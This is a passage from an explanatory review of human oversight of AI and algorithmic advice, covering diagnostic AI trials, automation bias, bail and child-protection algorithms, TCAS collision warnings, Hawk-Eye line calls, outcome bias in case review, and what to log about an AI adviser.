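An AI's second opinion is less useful if the AI has already seen the physician's diagnoses. It may simply repeat them, and the physician will take their presence on the AI's list as confirmation. This could partly explain why the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis. Tools such as AI Consult carry the same risk because they read the clinician's notes before commenting on them.

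The software can easily avoid this problem by sending the case to the model without the physician's answer, storing the result, and showing it only after she has committed to an answer. A second request can then compare the two. This keeps both opinions independent, which neither order in the trial fully achieved.

#### Time and acceptance

Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, or about 9%, but that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or 15%, and became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half matters in a clinic with 15-minute visits. The physicians didn't seem to mind: 98% of those who answered first said they enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of the others. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they were probably more receptive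 to the tool than most of their colleagues would be.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice makes clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice, but in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment it also made them less likely to accept correct advice. Answering first is therefore a good choice where the clinician is roughly as accurate as the AI, or where the AI's rare mistakes are dangerous. Where the AI is much better, clinicians lose some of the benefit of its advice. An organisation may still want to keep the first answers for later review.

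### Approving AI drafts before patients see them

In the studies so far, the physician worked through each case herself. Alternatively, the AI can do most of the work, and a doctor then decides whether to approve the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. The chatbot interviewed patients by text, under instructions not to suggest diagnoses or next steps. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor later read the conversation, edited the note and the message, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

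The doctor can review these queued drafts whenever she has time. Her approval is still a real-time check, because the patient gets no diagnosis or treatment until the doctor approves the draft.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. For comparison, early-career doctors interviewed the same patients under the same restriction, and so did a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who in the United States often treat patients under a doctor's supervision. The reviewing doctors didn't know whether a person or the AI had written each draft.

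| Author of the draft | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

The reviewers improved the AI's diagnoses in four cases and made them worse in 13. This is partly because a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The independent doctors who judged the edits may also have had different tastes from the reviewers, since many edits only shortened the AI's long notes. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a doctor's approval reliably improves quality.

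A 93.3% approval rate sounds like rubber-stamping. It isn't good evidence of automation bias, though, because reviewers approved exactly the same share of drafts from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The more worrying comparison is with the diagnoses. An automated rater found that the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 cases. The reviewers held back only four messages and improved only four diagnoses, so a few patients would probably have received a wrong leading diagnosis with a doctor's approval. (The right condition was somewhere on the AI's full list in 91.7% of cases.)

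Reviewers did better with invented details. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected these details, and that the AI and the human authors produced them at similar rates. A reviewer can check a made-up symptom against the transcript in seconds, but has to think through the whole case again to check a diagnosis. This pattern fits evidence, cited in the review of medical education, that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

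Review took about 40% less of the doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The reviewers still found it tiring, and they complained that they couldn't contact the patient themselves. Google paid for the study and employed nearly all the researchers.

The experiment can't show how often reviewers would approve a dangerous draft, because nobody planted errors in the drafts. The evidence so far suggests that approval is a weak safeguard, since reviewers let some wrong diagnoses through and made some correct ones wrong. A better test would include known errors and give each doctor a long queue, since a doctor's attention may be quite different by the fortieth draft.

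### Making people answer for the result

Tetlock's experiments showed that people who expect to justify a decision often think harder before they make it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether this expectation also reduces over-reliance on machines. They used a simulated flight task and told some participants that they would have to account for a particular aspect of their performance. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

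Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights with similar traps. Telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel responsible and to check their instruments.

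A pilot answers for her decisions every working day, so an experimenter's reminder that she is accountable adds little. The same is probably true of an experienced doctor, who might be influenced more by a colleague reading a sample of her files than by a sentence in the instructions.

In a later experiment, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more with the AI. This suggests that accountability can make people more cooperative towards a machine as well as more careful, though the experiment didn't test bad advice.

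It therefore matters what people are accountable for. Someone accountable for accuracy has as much reason to reject wrong advice as to accept right advice, which is what a good remedy needs. Penda ranked clinicians by how often they left a red alert unresolved, which gives them a reason to follow every red alert, including the few that are wrong. A clinic could avoid this by having a reviewer judge a sample of clinicians' responses to alerts and give credit for justified overrides.

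Of these remedies, holding people accountable for accuracy has the best rationale for reducing acceptance of wrong advice without also reducing acceptance of correct advice. But the supporting evidence comes from a laboratory flight task, and the trial with professionals found no effect.

### When a person and an AI beat either alone

All these remedies make sense only if keeping a person in the decision is worthwhile. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this with 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

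| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People with AI usually did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

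Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own score.

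The two results differ in how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's when only one was right. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent, and that the pair is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. With the birds, exactly one is right in about 36% of cases, and people must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of those to reach 90% accuracy overall. If they had always trusted themselves, they would have been right in 61% of those cases. With the hotel reviews, exactly one is right in about 48% of cases, and people chose correctly in only about 60% of those. They would have done better, at 69%, by always trusting the AI.

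Making people rely less on the AI would therefore help the birdwatchers less than hoped, because they already choose well, and it would make the hotel-review readers' decisions worse. The hotel-review readers need either a way to recognise the cases they judge poorly or a smaller part in the decision.

Three of the experiments tried the second option by dividing the task between the person and the AI in advance. On average, the pair did better than either alone, but the estimate is very uncertain (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). Similarly, the Swedish breast-screening trial used an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan.

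The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one task. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI improves, more tasks will move into the bottom row of the table, where the person lowers the score. Everett and colleagues' physicians may already be in that row, since both groups scored slightly lower on average than the AI alone, although neither difference was statistically significant.

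An organisation may have good reasons to keep a person in charge anyway. The law may require it, or the person may know things about the patient that aren't in the file. The useful comparison is then between the person with AI advice and the person alone, and the person with advice usually decides better.

### From written cases to patients

Nearly all of these experiments with doctors used written or acted cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested AI suggestions during spoken consultations, notes that most randomised trials of such tools have used fixed text or structured tasks. A written case gives the physician the history, examination findings and test results, whereas in a clinic she has to decide what to ask and what to test. An AI's wrong first suggestion could then stop her from asking a question that would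 have revealed the error. Experiments with written cases can't detect that kind of over-reliance. They may also favour the AI, which was trained on many similar cases.

The error rate is also unrealistic. Half of the recommendations in the flawed sets were wrong, compared with about 4% of the serious alerts that the panel reviewed at Penda. If wrong advice lowers the score on a flawed case by 28 points, it lowers the average score by 14 points in the experiment but by only about one point in a clinic where 4% of the advice is wrong. But people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so the loss on each flawed case could be larger in practice than in the experiment.

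One trial with real patients found no sign that physicians copied from a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could tell the two sets apart barely better than chance, and they didn't differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This suggests that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it, or had copied it only in the occasional case where it was wrong.

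The experiments are therefore better at showing that over-reliance exists, and which designs make it better or worse, than at predicting how many patients it will harm. Researchers can't plant errors in real treatment, but they could plant them in a queue of drafts awaiting a doctor's approval, as long as the software kept planted drafts from reaching patients even if a doctor approved them. The clinic would then learn how often its doctors catch a bad draft on an ordinary working day. If it also planted drafts it knew to be sound, it could learn how often they reject good ones.

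## Studies of real decisions outside medicine

Machines also advise on or correct the decisions of pilots, bail judges, child protection workers and tennis umpires. The machines in these studies were simpler than today's AI advisers, but the decisions affected real people.

| Decision | When the machine comes in | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | Less than a minute before a possible collision | Accident investigations |
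| Whether to require cash bail | Before the judge decides | Randomised trial with one judge |
| Whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect | During the discussion, before the team decides | Randomised trial with 4,681 children |
| Whether a tennis ball landed in or out | Seconds after the call | Comparison of tournaments with and without review |

### Collision warnings in the cockpit

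Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they could meet. It first issues a traffic advisory to alert the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilots still fly the aircraft, so TCAS is a real-time check on the path they are already following.

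Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, is a last line of defence if they fail, according to a report by Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal. When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the crew must follow it, even if that means disobeying a controller. The system is designed on the assumption that the other crew will also comply with its advisory, and a controller who can't see the advisories may send an aircraft the wrong way.

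On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were about to cross paths over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Boeing's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) gave a traffic advisory at 21:34:42 and a resolution advisory to descend 14 seconds later, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb, but within seconds of that advisory a Swiss controller told them to descend. According to AIN's aviation news report *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), they didn't answer at first. He repeated the instruction 14 seconds later, and they acknowledged it and continued down. The Boeing's crew had obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. They collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* by the FAA, the American regulator.

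The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, they would probably have avoided the collision. TCAS would have had one aircraft climb and the other descend, while the controller's instructions would have kept the Boeing level as the Tupolev passed below.

The rules hadn't settled whether pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system or the controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticised the Swiss air traffic service most widely, but also found international rules on collision advisories ambiguous. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a blog post on the investigation, says the system's guide for pilots called it a "back-up" to air traffic control. A crew could reasonably take that to mean the controller had the final say.

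#### Reviews after the flight

A near miss had already exposed the same problem on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted a collision advisory, according to James Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*. Japan's investigators also asked for a rule that gave the advisory priority, but they published their report eleven days after the Überlingen collision. MiGFlug reports that the international rule changed in November 2003, nearly three years after the near miss.

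Investigators later found that the rules left a crew free to ignore a TCAS warning. TCAS could tell two crews how to avoid each other, but it couldn't change those rules. The investigators found the flaw too late to help the people in the collision over Überlingen.

Airlines also review flights on which nothing went wrong. In flight-data analysis, software searches data from aircraft recorders for flights that exceeded set limits, for example by approaching too fast or landing hard. Analysts then look for patterns across flights. If many crews approach one runway too steeply, the cause may be a badly designed procedure, which no single crew is likely to recognise. The same data can show how often crews follow collision advisories. But the analysis takes place after the flight, so it could not have helped the Tupolev's crew, who had 36 seconds between the advisory and the collision.

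These accident reports can't show how many collisions the warnings prevent, because they cover only cases in which something went wrong. A randomised trial isn't possible either, since no regulator would let an airline switch off the warnings on half its flights. The evidence from aviation is therefore more useful for designing checks than for estimating how much they help.

### Bail hearings in Wisconsin

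At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the arrestee's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

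The county gave judges the assessment for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants for two and a half years, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total.

#### What the judge never finds out

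A judge's mistake is visible if she releases someone who then misses court, but not if she requires cash bail from someone who would have come to court anyway. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they observe.

Randomisation offers a way around it, as an invented example shows.

| Per 1,000 arrestees | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
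|---|---|---|
| Released, then missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Released, then came to court | 600 | 620 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Nobody knows how many of the 250 in either group would have come to court on a signature bond. But chance alone decided which cases came with a score, so about the same number of people in each group would have come to court if released. With the score, the judge released 20 more of them. She must therefore have imposed cash bail on 20 fewer of them. She also released 20 fewer people who missed court, so she made 40 fewer mistakes in all. In general:

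change in mistakes = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

The method gives the difference in mistakes between the two groups, but not the total number in each. It also assumes that the score affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. If the judge told an arrestee he had been rated high-risk, and he behaved differently as a result, the comparison would no longer be valid.

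#### What the score changed

In the real trial, the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions by any of the three measures, though she took some notice of it. Her decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she couldn't see it and 75.5% when she could. When the recommendation was cash bail, she chose a signature bond in 57% of cases without the score and 48% with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, she required cash bail in 15% of cases without the score and 11% with it. These changes almost cancelled out, so she required cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups.

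Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, imposing more unnecessary cash bail. This held even though they could only calculate a range for its performance, since it never decided real cases. They found the same for Llama 3, a now-dated open language model, when they gave it the facts the PSA is based on.

Only one judge took part, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, which reports their own trial in child protection. She also saw scores in half her cases, so she may have learned what scores to expect and applied that knowledge to the rest, which would hide some of the benefit. In January 2020, the county began printing the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody, four years before the researchers presented their results to local officials (Dane County Community Justice Council, *Dane County CJC Learns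 Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*, 2024).

#### Whether judges override well

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied many more judges, with less favorable results. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The decisions came from one American city and began in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

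This was not a randomised trial. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, this type of study relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random. If one judge is stricter than another, the people the lenient judge releases but the stricter judge would have detained show how some of the stricter judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether a judge beats an algorithm, but the judge in Dane County may resemble the 10%. The algorithms and local practices also differed. The answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful release. A court that cared mainly about missed hearings couldn't draw that conclusion from their data.

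A court could respond to Angelova and colleagues' result by making overrides harder. That would prevent many bad overrides, but also some by the few judges who override well. Reviewing each judge's record first would let the court target only the judges who override badly, though it would need enough cases per judge and a way to estimate what detained people would have done if released.

#### Pressure and cover

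Public accountability doesn't seem to improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges knew which mistake voters would punish, so they had reason to avoid it but little reason to think harder. Tetlock's experiments found a similar shift in people who knew their audience's politics.

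*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Alex Albright, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations from an algorithm in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can protect a judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm favoured release.

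*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also identifies large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to the advice.

### Reports of child abuse and neglect

Grimon and Mills found clearer benefits in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers review new reports of possible child abuse or neglect every weekday morning. The teams have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and they send one for about 30% of reports.

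The algorithm predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years and gives a score from 1 to 20. It relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services. It doesn't use the new allegation, which the team has just heard read aloud. The workers already had access to nearly all the data it uses, but they would have had to find and combine it themselves.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and the tool showed scores only for households in one group. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group. Workers didn't have to look at the score, but according to their notes, they did in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

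To measure harm, the researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state. An agency's own records partly reflect its decisions, so a child whom nobody investigates can appear safe in them. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure, since most childhood injuries have nothing to do with abuse, but they don't depend on what the team decided to write down.

| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of access to the score |
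|---|---|---|
| Index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment | 0 (reference) | −0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) |
| Hospital visits for injury, per 1,000 children | 166 | −34 (p = 0.068) |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points (p = 0.004) |

Injuries fell by 21%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71 fewer visits per 1,000 children to 3 more. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison of the worst 1%. They had specified the six measures in the index beforehand, but not how to combine them. The estimates for all six measures show an improvement. Children did no better when the tool was meant to show a score but was temporarily unavailable, which suggests that the score itself mattered.

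The effect is still surprisingly large for a tool that didn't increase the number of investigations. The true figure is probably smaller than 21%, because a trial of this size can detect an effect on injuries only if the estimate happens to be large. The trial also found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though it was too small to estimate the effect on removals precisely.

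#### How a score helped without people obeying it

Workers who had the score didn't investigate more children with high scores. They seem to have become better in other ways at choosing which children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate later had less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations, than the children whom teams without the score decided not to investigate (p just under 0.1). Investigators found an injury in about 11% of investigated cases when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

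Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and left them more time to think about what had changed. The teams' notes fit this explanation. With the score, workers mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words that separated past events from present ones. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

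A high score can also be a poor reason to investigate. The algorithm predicts how much danger a child is in but not whether a visit would reduce it, which the team has to decide. A family with a long record may have been investigated a few months earlier, and another visit may add little.

The trial found no sign that the tool repeated the bias in old records, which is a common worry about such tools. Its estimates suggest that gaps in harm between groups of children shrank by half or more, but those reductions could be due to chance. When workers had no score, low-scoring Black children were much more likely than other low-scoring children to face an investigation, but the two groups were about equally likely to face one when workers had the score. This is encouraging, but only 170 children in the sample were recorded as Black.

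The results may differ from those in Dane County because the judges and the social workers lacked different things. A bail judge already has the criminal record that the PSA turns into a number. The social workers had scattered records and little time, but they had several people to discuss the score with. They also knew what the score left out, because they had just heard it.

### Line calls in tennis

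The first three settings involve advice before a decision. Tennis shows what happens when a machine corrects people afterwards and they know it might.

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Each player has two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the official was right. A large screen shows the result seconds later, and that result replaces the official's call if the two differ.

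*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye had recorded every bounce before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could judge officials by the same standard in both periods. They also separated each official's first call from any later correction.

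Officials' initial calls changed, before any correction by the machine. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they wrongly called it "in" 8.6 percentage points more often than before, up from about 25%. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 percentage points less often.

Umpires had a good reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out". If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over and the winner is clear. An "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire must also decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start an argument in front of a full stadium.

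The number of mistakes changed less than their type. After adjustment for differences between the matches, the share of calls within 100 mm of the line that officials got wrong fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Other researchers sometimes describe the study as showing a fall in total errors, but that claim isn't in its current version. The results offer some reassurance that having a machine to catch their mistakes didn't make officials careless. But for fast serves landing within 20 mm of the line, first calls got worse by 7.3 percentage points.

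The unadjusted figures show how much of the improvement came from the machine.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called "in" at first | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrongly called "out" at first | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| All first mistakes | 13.89 | 12.46 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 0 | 3.44 |
| Mistakes left | 13.89 | 9.02 |

Review reduced mistakes by about 4.9 per 100 close calls. Corrections account for 3.4 of these, and changes in the officials' own calls account for the other 1.4. Although the machine is extremely accurate, it removed only about 28% of the mistakes in the initial calls, because players had to notice the mistakes and challenge them.

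Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, so other changes could have affected the calls. When the researchers looked only at events they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But evidence from within matches supports their explanation. After a reversal, officials became less likely to repeat the same type of mistake, and they reacted more strongly to a reversed "out" call than to a reversed "in" call.

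Whether the shift is good depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Almog and colleagues calculate that the shift reduces the value of review if a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call. The same could happen in a clinic that audits unnecessary antibiotics but not untreated infections. Its doctors might prescribe fewer antibiotics to all patients, including those who need them, and the audit would show only the drop in unnecessary prescriptions.

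#### Baseball's version

Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, and players can challenge the call. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed more than four million pitches since 2015 and 8,447 challenges, of which 53.6% succeeded.

Umpires moved the edge of their strike zone closer to the machine's than earlier trends predicted, but they didn't apply that edge any more consistently than the trend predicted. In signal detection terms, they changed their criterion for calling a strike without clearly getting better at telling balls from strikes. Part of the shift may be a response to the new definition of the strike zone that the league introduced the same season.

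After the machine overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust their calls at that edge of the strike zone for the rest of the game. This adjustment was no longer detectable at the start of their next game, though a small lasting effect is still possible. Rapid correction can therefore change behaviour without teaching a lasting skill.

### What carries over to AI advisers

In tennis, everyone accepts that a ball lands either in or out, and Hawk-Eye's makers report an average error of 3.6 mm. At Penda, doctors reading the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. If a clinic corrected its staff as publicly as tennis umpires are corrected, they might learn to please whoever was reviewing them. Automatic correction suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether a dose exceeds a safe limit.

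The speed of feedback is easy to overstate, because an AI's opinion of a decision can arrive long before the outcome is known. A clinician using AI Consult learns almost at once whether the software agrees with her, but she may not find out for weeks whether the patient got better. An umpire learns immediately whether a call was right, because Hawk-Eye's verdict is accepted as correct. A bail judge waits months to learn what happened to the people she released, and she never learns what the people she detained would have done if released.

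Pilots can follow a collision advisory without debate because the system measures the danger directly and coordinates with the other aircraft. A judge shouldn't defer to a bail algorithm in the same way if it would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge would. Most AI advisers fall between the two, so an organisation could give priority to a few types of warning that have proved reliable and leave the rest to the person's judgement. It should also decide in advance what staff must do when a supervisor and the software disagree, because the Überlingen collision showed the danger of letting each person choose separately.

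The child protection trial is a reason not to treat any of these features as essential. The workers had no fast feedback, no agreed right answer and no duty to follow the score, yet their decisions seem to have protected children better. They did have a clear idea of what information the algorithm lacked. That may be harder with a language model that is given the whole file, including the new allegation, because its users can't easily tell what is left for them to add.

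## What later review can and cannot detect

Outcome bias can make a sensible decision look careless to a reviewer who knows how the case ended. She has to set that knowledge aside to judge the decision fairly.

### The same care with a different ending

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured how much a patient's outcome affects doctors' judgments of the care. They collected 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient, some temporarily and some permanently, and wrote a second version of each that changed only the severity of the injury. They randomly divided the versions among 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

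Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

A hospital that relies on such ratings may retrain a careful anaesthetist whose patient was unlucky. It may also overlook a careless one whose patients happened to recover, and nobody is likely to complain about him.

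Outcome bias also affects teaching. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee GPs scored decisions in six written cases whose good and bad endings differed by a single sentence. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or less means insufficient. Supervisors also made more criticisms after a bad ending, and their criticisms were twice as likely to be specific as their praise. A trainee whose patient recovers therefore probably learns less about the gaps in her reasoning.

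Outcome bias doesn't always appear. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, an experiment with 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, found lower ratings of care after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case that the researchers had designed to show excellent care. Outcome bias may matter most when the quality of care is debatable, which is also when a hospital most needs a review.

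Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough to keep it from affecting their judgment. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well, even though they knew they had all the information the decision maker had. The participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't.

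### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers also disagree with one another, as the doctors who rated Penda's records did. Similarly, two radiologists can read the same chest X-ray differently because the criteria for heart failure and pneumonia are ambiguous, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by an American government agency.

Averaging several opinions helps. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k independent ratings has a reliability of

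k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

When r is 0.25, roughly the level at Penda, three reviewers bring the reliability to 0.5, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. No clinic will ask nine doctors to read a routine file, but several opinions seem a reasonable minimum when a review could end someone's career.

A clinic that wants to know its overall error rate will get a better estimate if each of the nine doctors reads a different file, because random disagreement averages out across files as well as across reviewers.

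But averaging can't remove a bias that the reviewers share. If all nine know that the patient died, they will all tend to judge too harshly.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Some wrong decisions never appear in the results, such as detaining someone who would have returned to court. In the invented example below, two judges each see 1,000 arrestees, 200 of whom would miss court if released.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
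|---|---|---|
| Released, then came to court | 680 | 450 |
| Released, then missed court | 120 | 50 |
| Detained, would have missed court | 80 | 150 |
| Detained, would have come to court | 120 | 350 |
| Mistakes in the court's records | 120 | 50 |
| All mistakes | 240 | 400 |

The strict judge looks better in an audit of missed court dates, although she made far more mistakes. If the lenient judge's promotion depended on that audit, he could improve his score by detaining more people.

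Recruiters have the same problem, because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. A clinic that sends a patient home may not hear that she later went to a hospital across town.

Better records can help the clinic review its decisions, as statewide hospital records helped the researchers who studied child protection in Colorado. But they can't show the court whether a detained person would have missed a hearing, because that person never had the chance. Even with the randomised trial in Dane County, the judge couldn't learn which of her own decisions to impose cash bail were wrong.

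### Preparing files for a fair review

AHRQ PSNet recommends withholding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the process of care with a structured method. This means someone other than the reviewers has to prepare the file by removing any notes or test results that came after the decision.

Even if a hospital hides the outcome in each file, reviewers can infer it if they know that they see only cases in which a patient was harmed. To avoid this, the hospital can mix those files with an equal number of uneventful ones.

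Later review also needs a random sample to estimate how often decisions are wrong. In the simple model's example, 10 of the 19 files with visible harm contained errors, although only a tenth of all decisions were wrong. An estimate based on those 19 files would be about five times the true error rate.

Reviewers who never learn the outcome may miss a danger that none of them would have thought of. A panel can avoid this by recording its rating of the decision first and then reading what happened. This is the same safeguard as asking a doctor for her own diagnosis before showing her the AI's.

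### What to record about an AI adviser

To review the software as well as the person, an organisation needs a record of what passed between them.

| What to record | What it helps a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| Everything the software received | Whether it had the necessary facts, and whether it had already read the person's opinion |
| The advice and when it appeared | Whether the advice was right and came early enough to use |
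| The model version and settings | Whether a change in results followed a change in the software |
| The person's view before the advice | Whether she would have been right without it |
| Her final decision | How far the advice moved her |
| Any override and the reason for it | Whether she knew something that the software didn't |

The person's first answer is the easiest item to leave out and one of the most useful. Suppose a doctor's final decisions match the AI's advice in 90% of cases. She may be copying it, or both may usually be right, and her final decisions alone can't show which. If her first answers are also recorded, a reviewer can count how often the advice moved her from wrong to right and from right to wrong. A hospital can use those counts to calculate the simple model's two response rates for its own staff, a for correct flags and b for false ones.

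Reviewers need to know why a doctor overrode an alert, because the file rarely contains everything the doctor knew. A short note giving the reason would have helped the Penda panel judge clinicians' responses to serious alerts, but staff who must write one for every trivial alert may start entering the same stock phrase each time.

The log should also include cases in which the software issued no alert. An organisation that stores only alerts can count false alarms but cannot find the problems the software missed.

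### How many cases a reviewer needs

Even a complete log may contain too few serious cases to show that the software has become worse. Suppose an AI adviser used to detect 90% of patients with a dangerous condition, and a hospital wants to know if that figure, its sensitivity, has fallen to 80%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of patients with the condition that the hospital needs is

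n = [1.96·√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84·√(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

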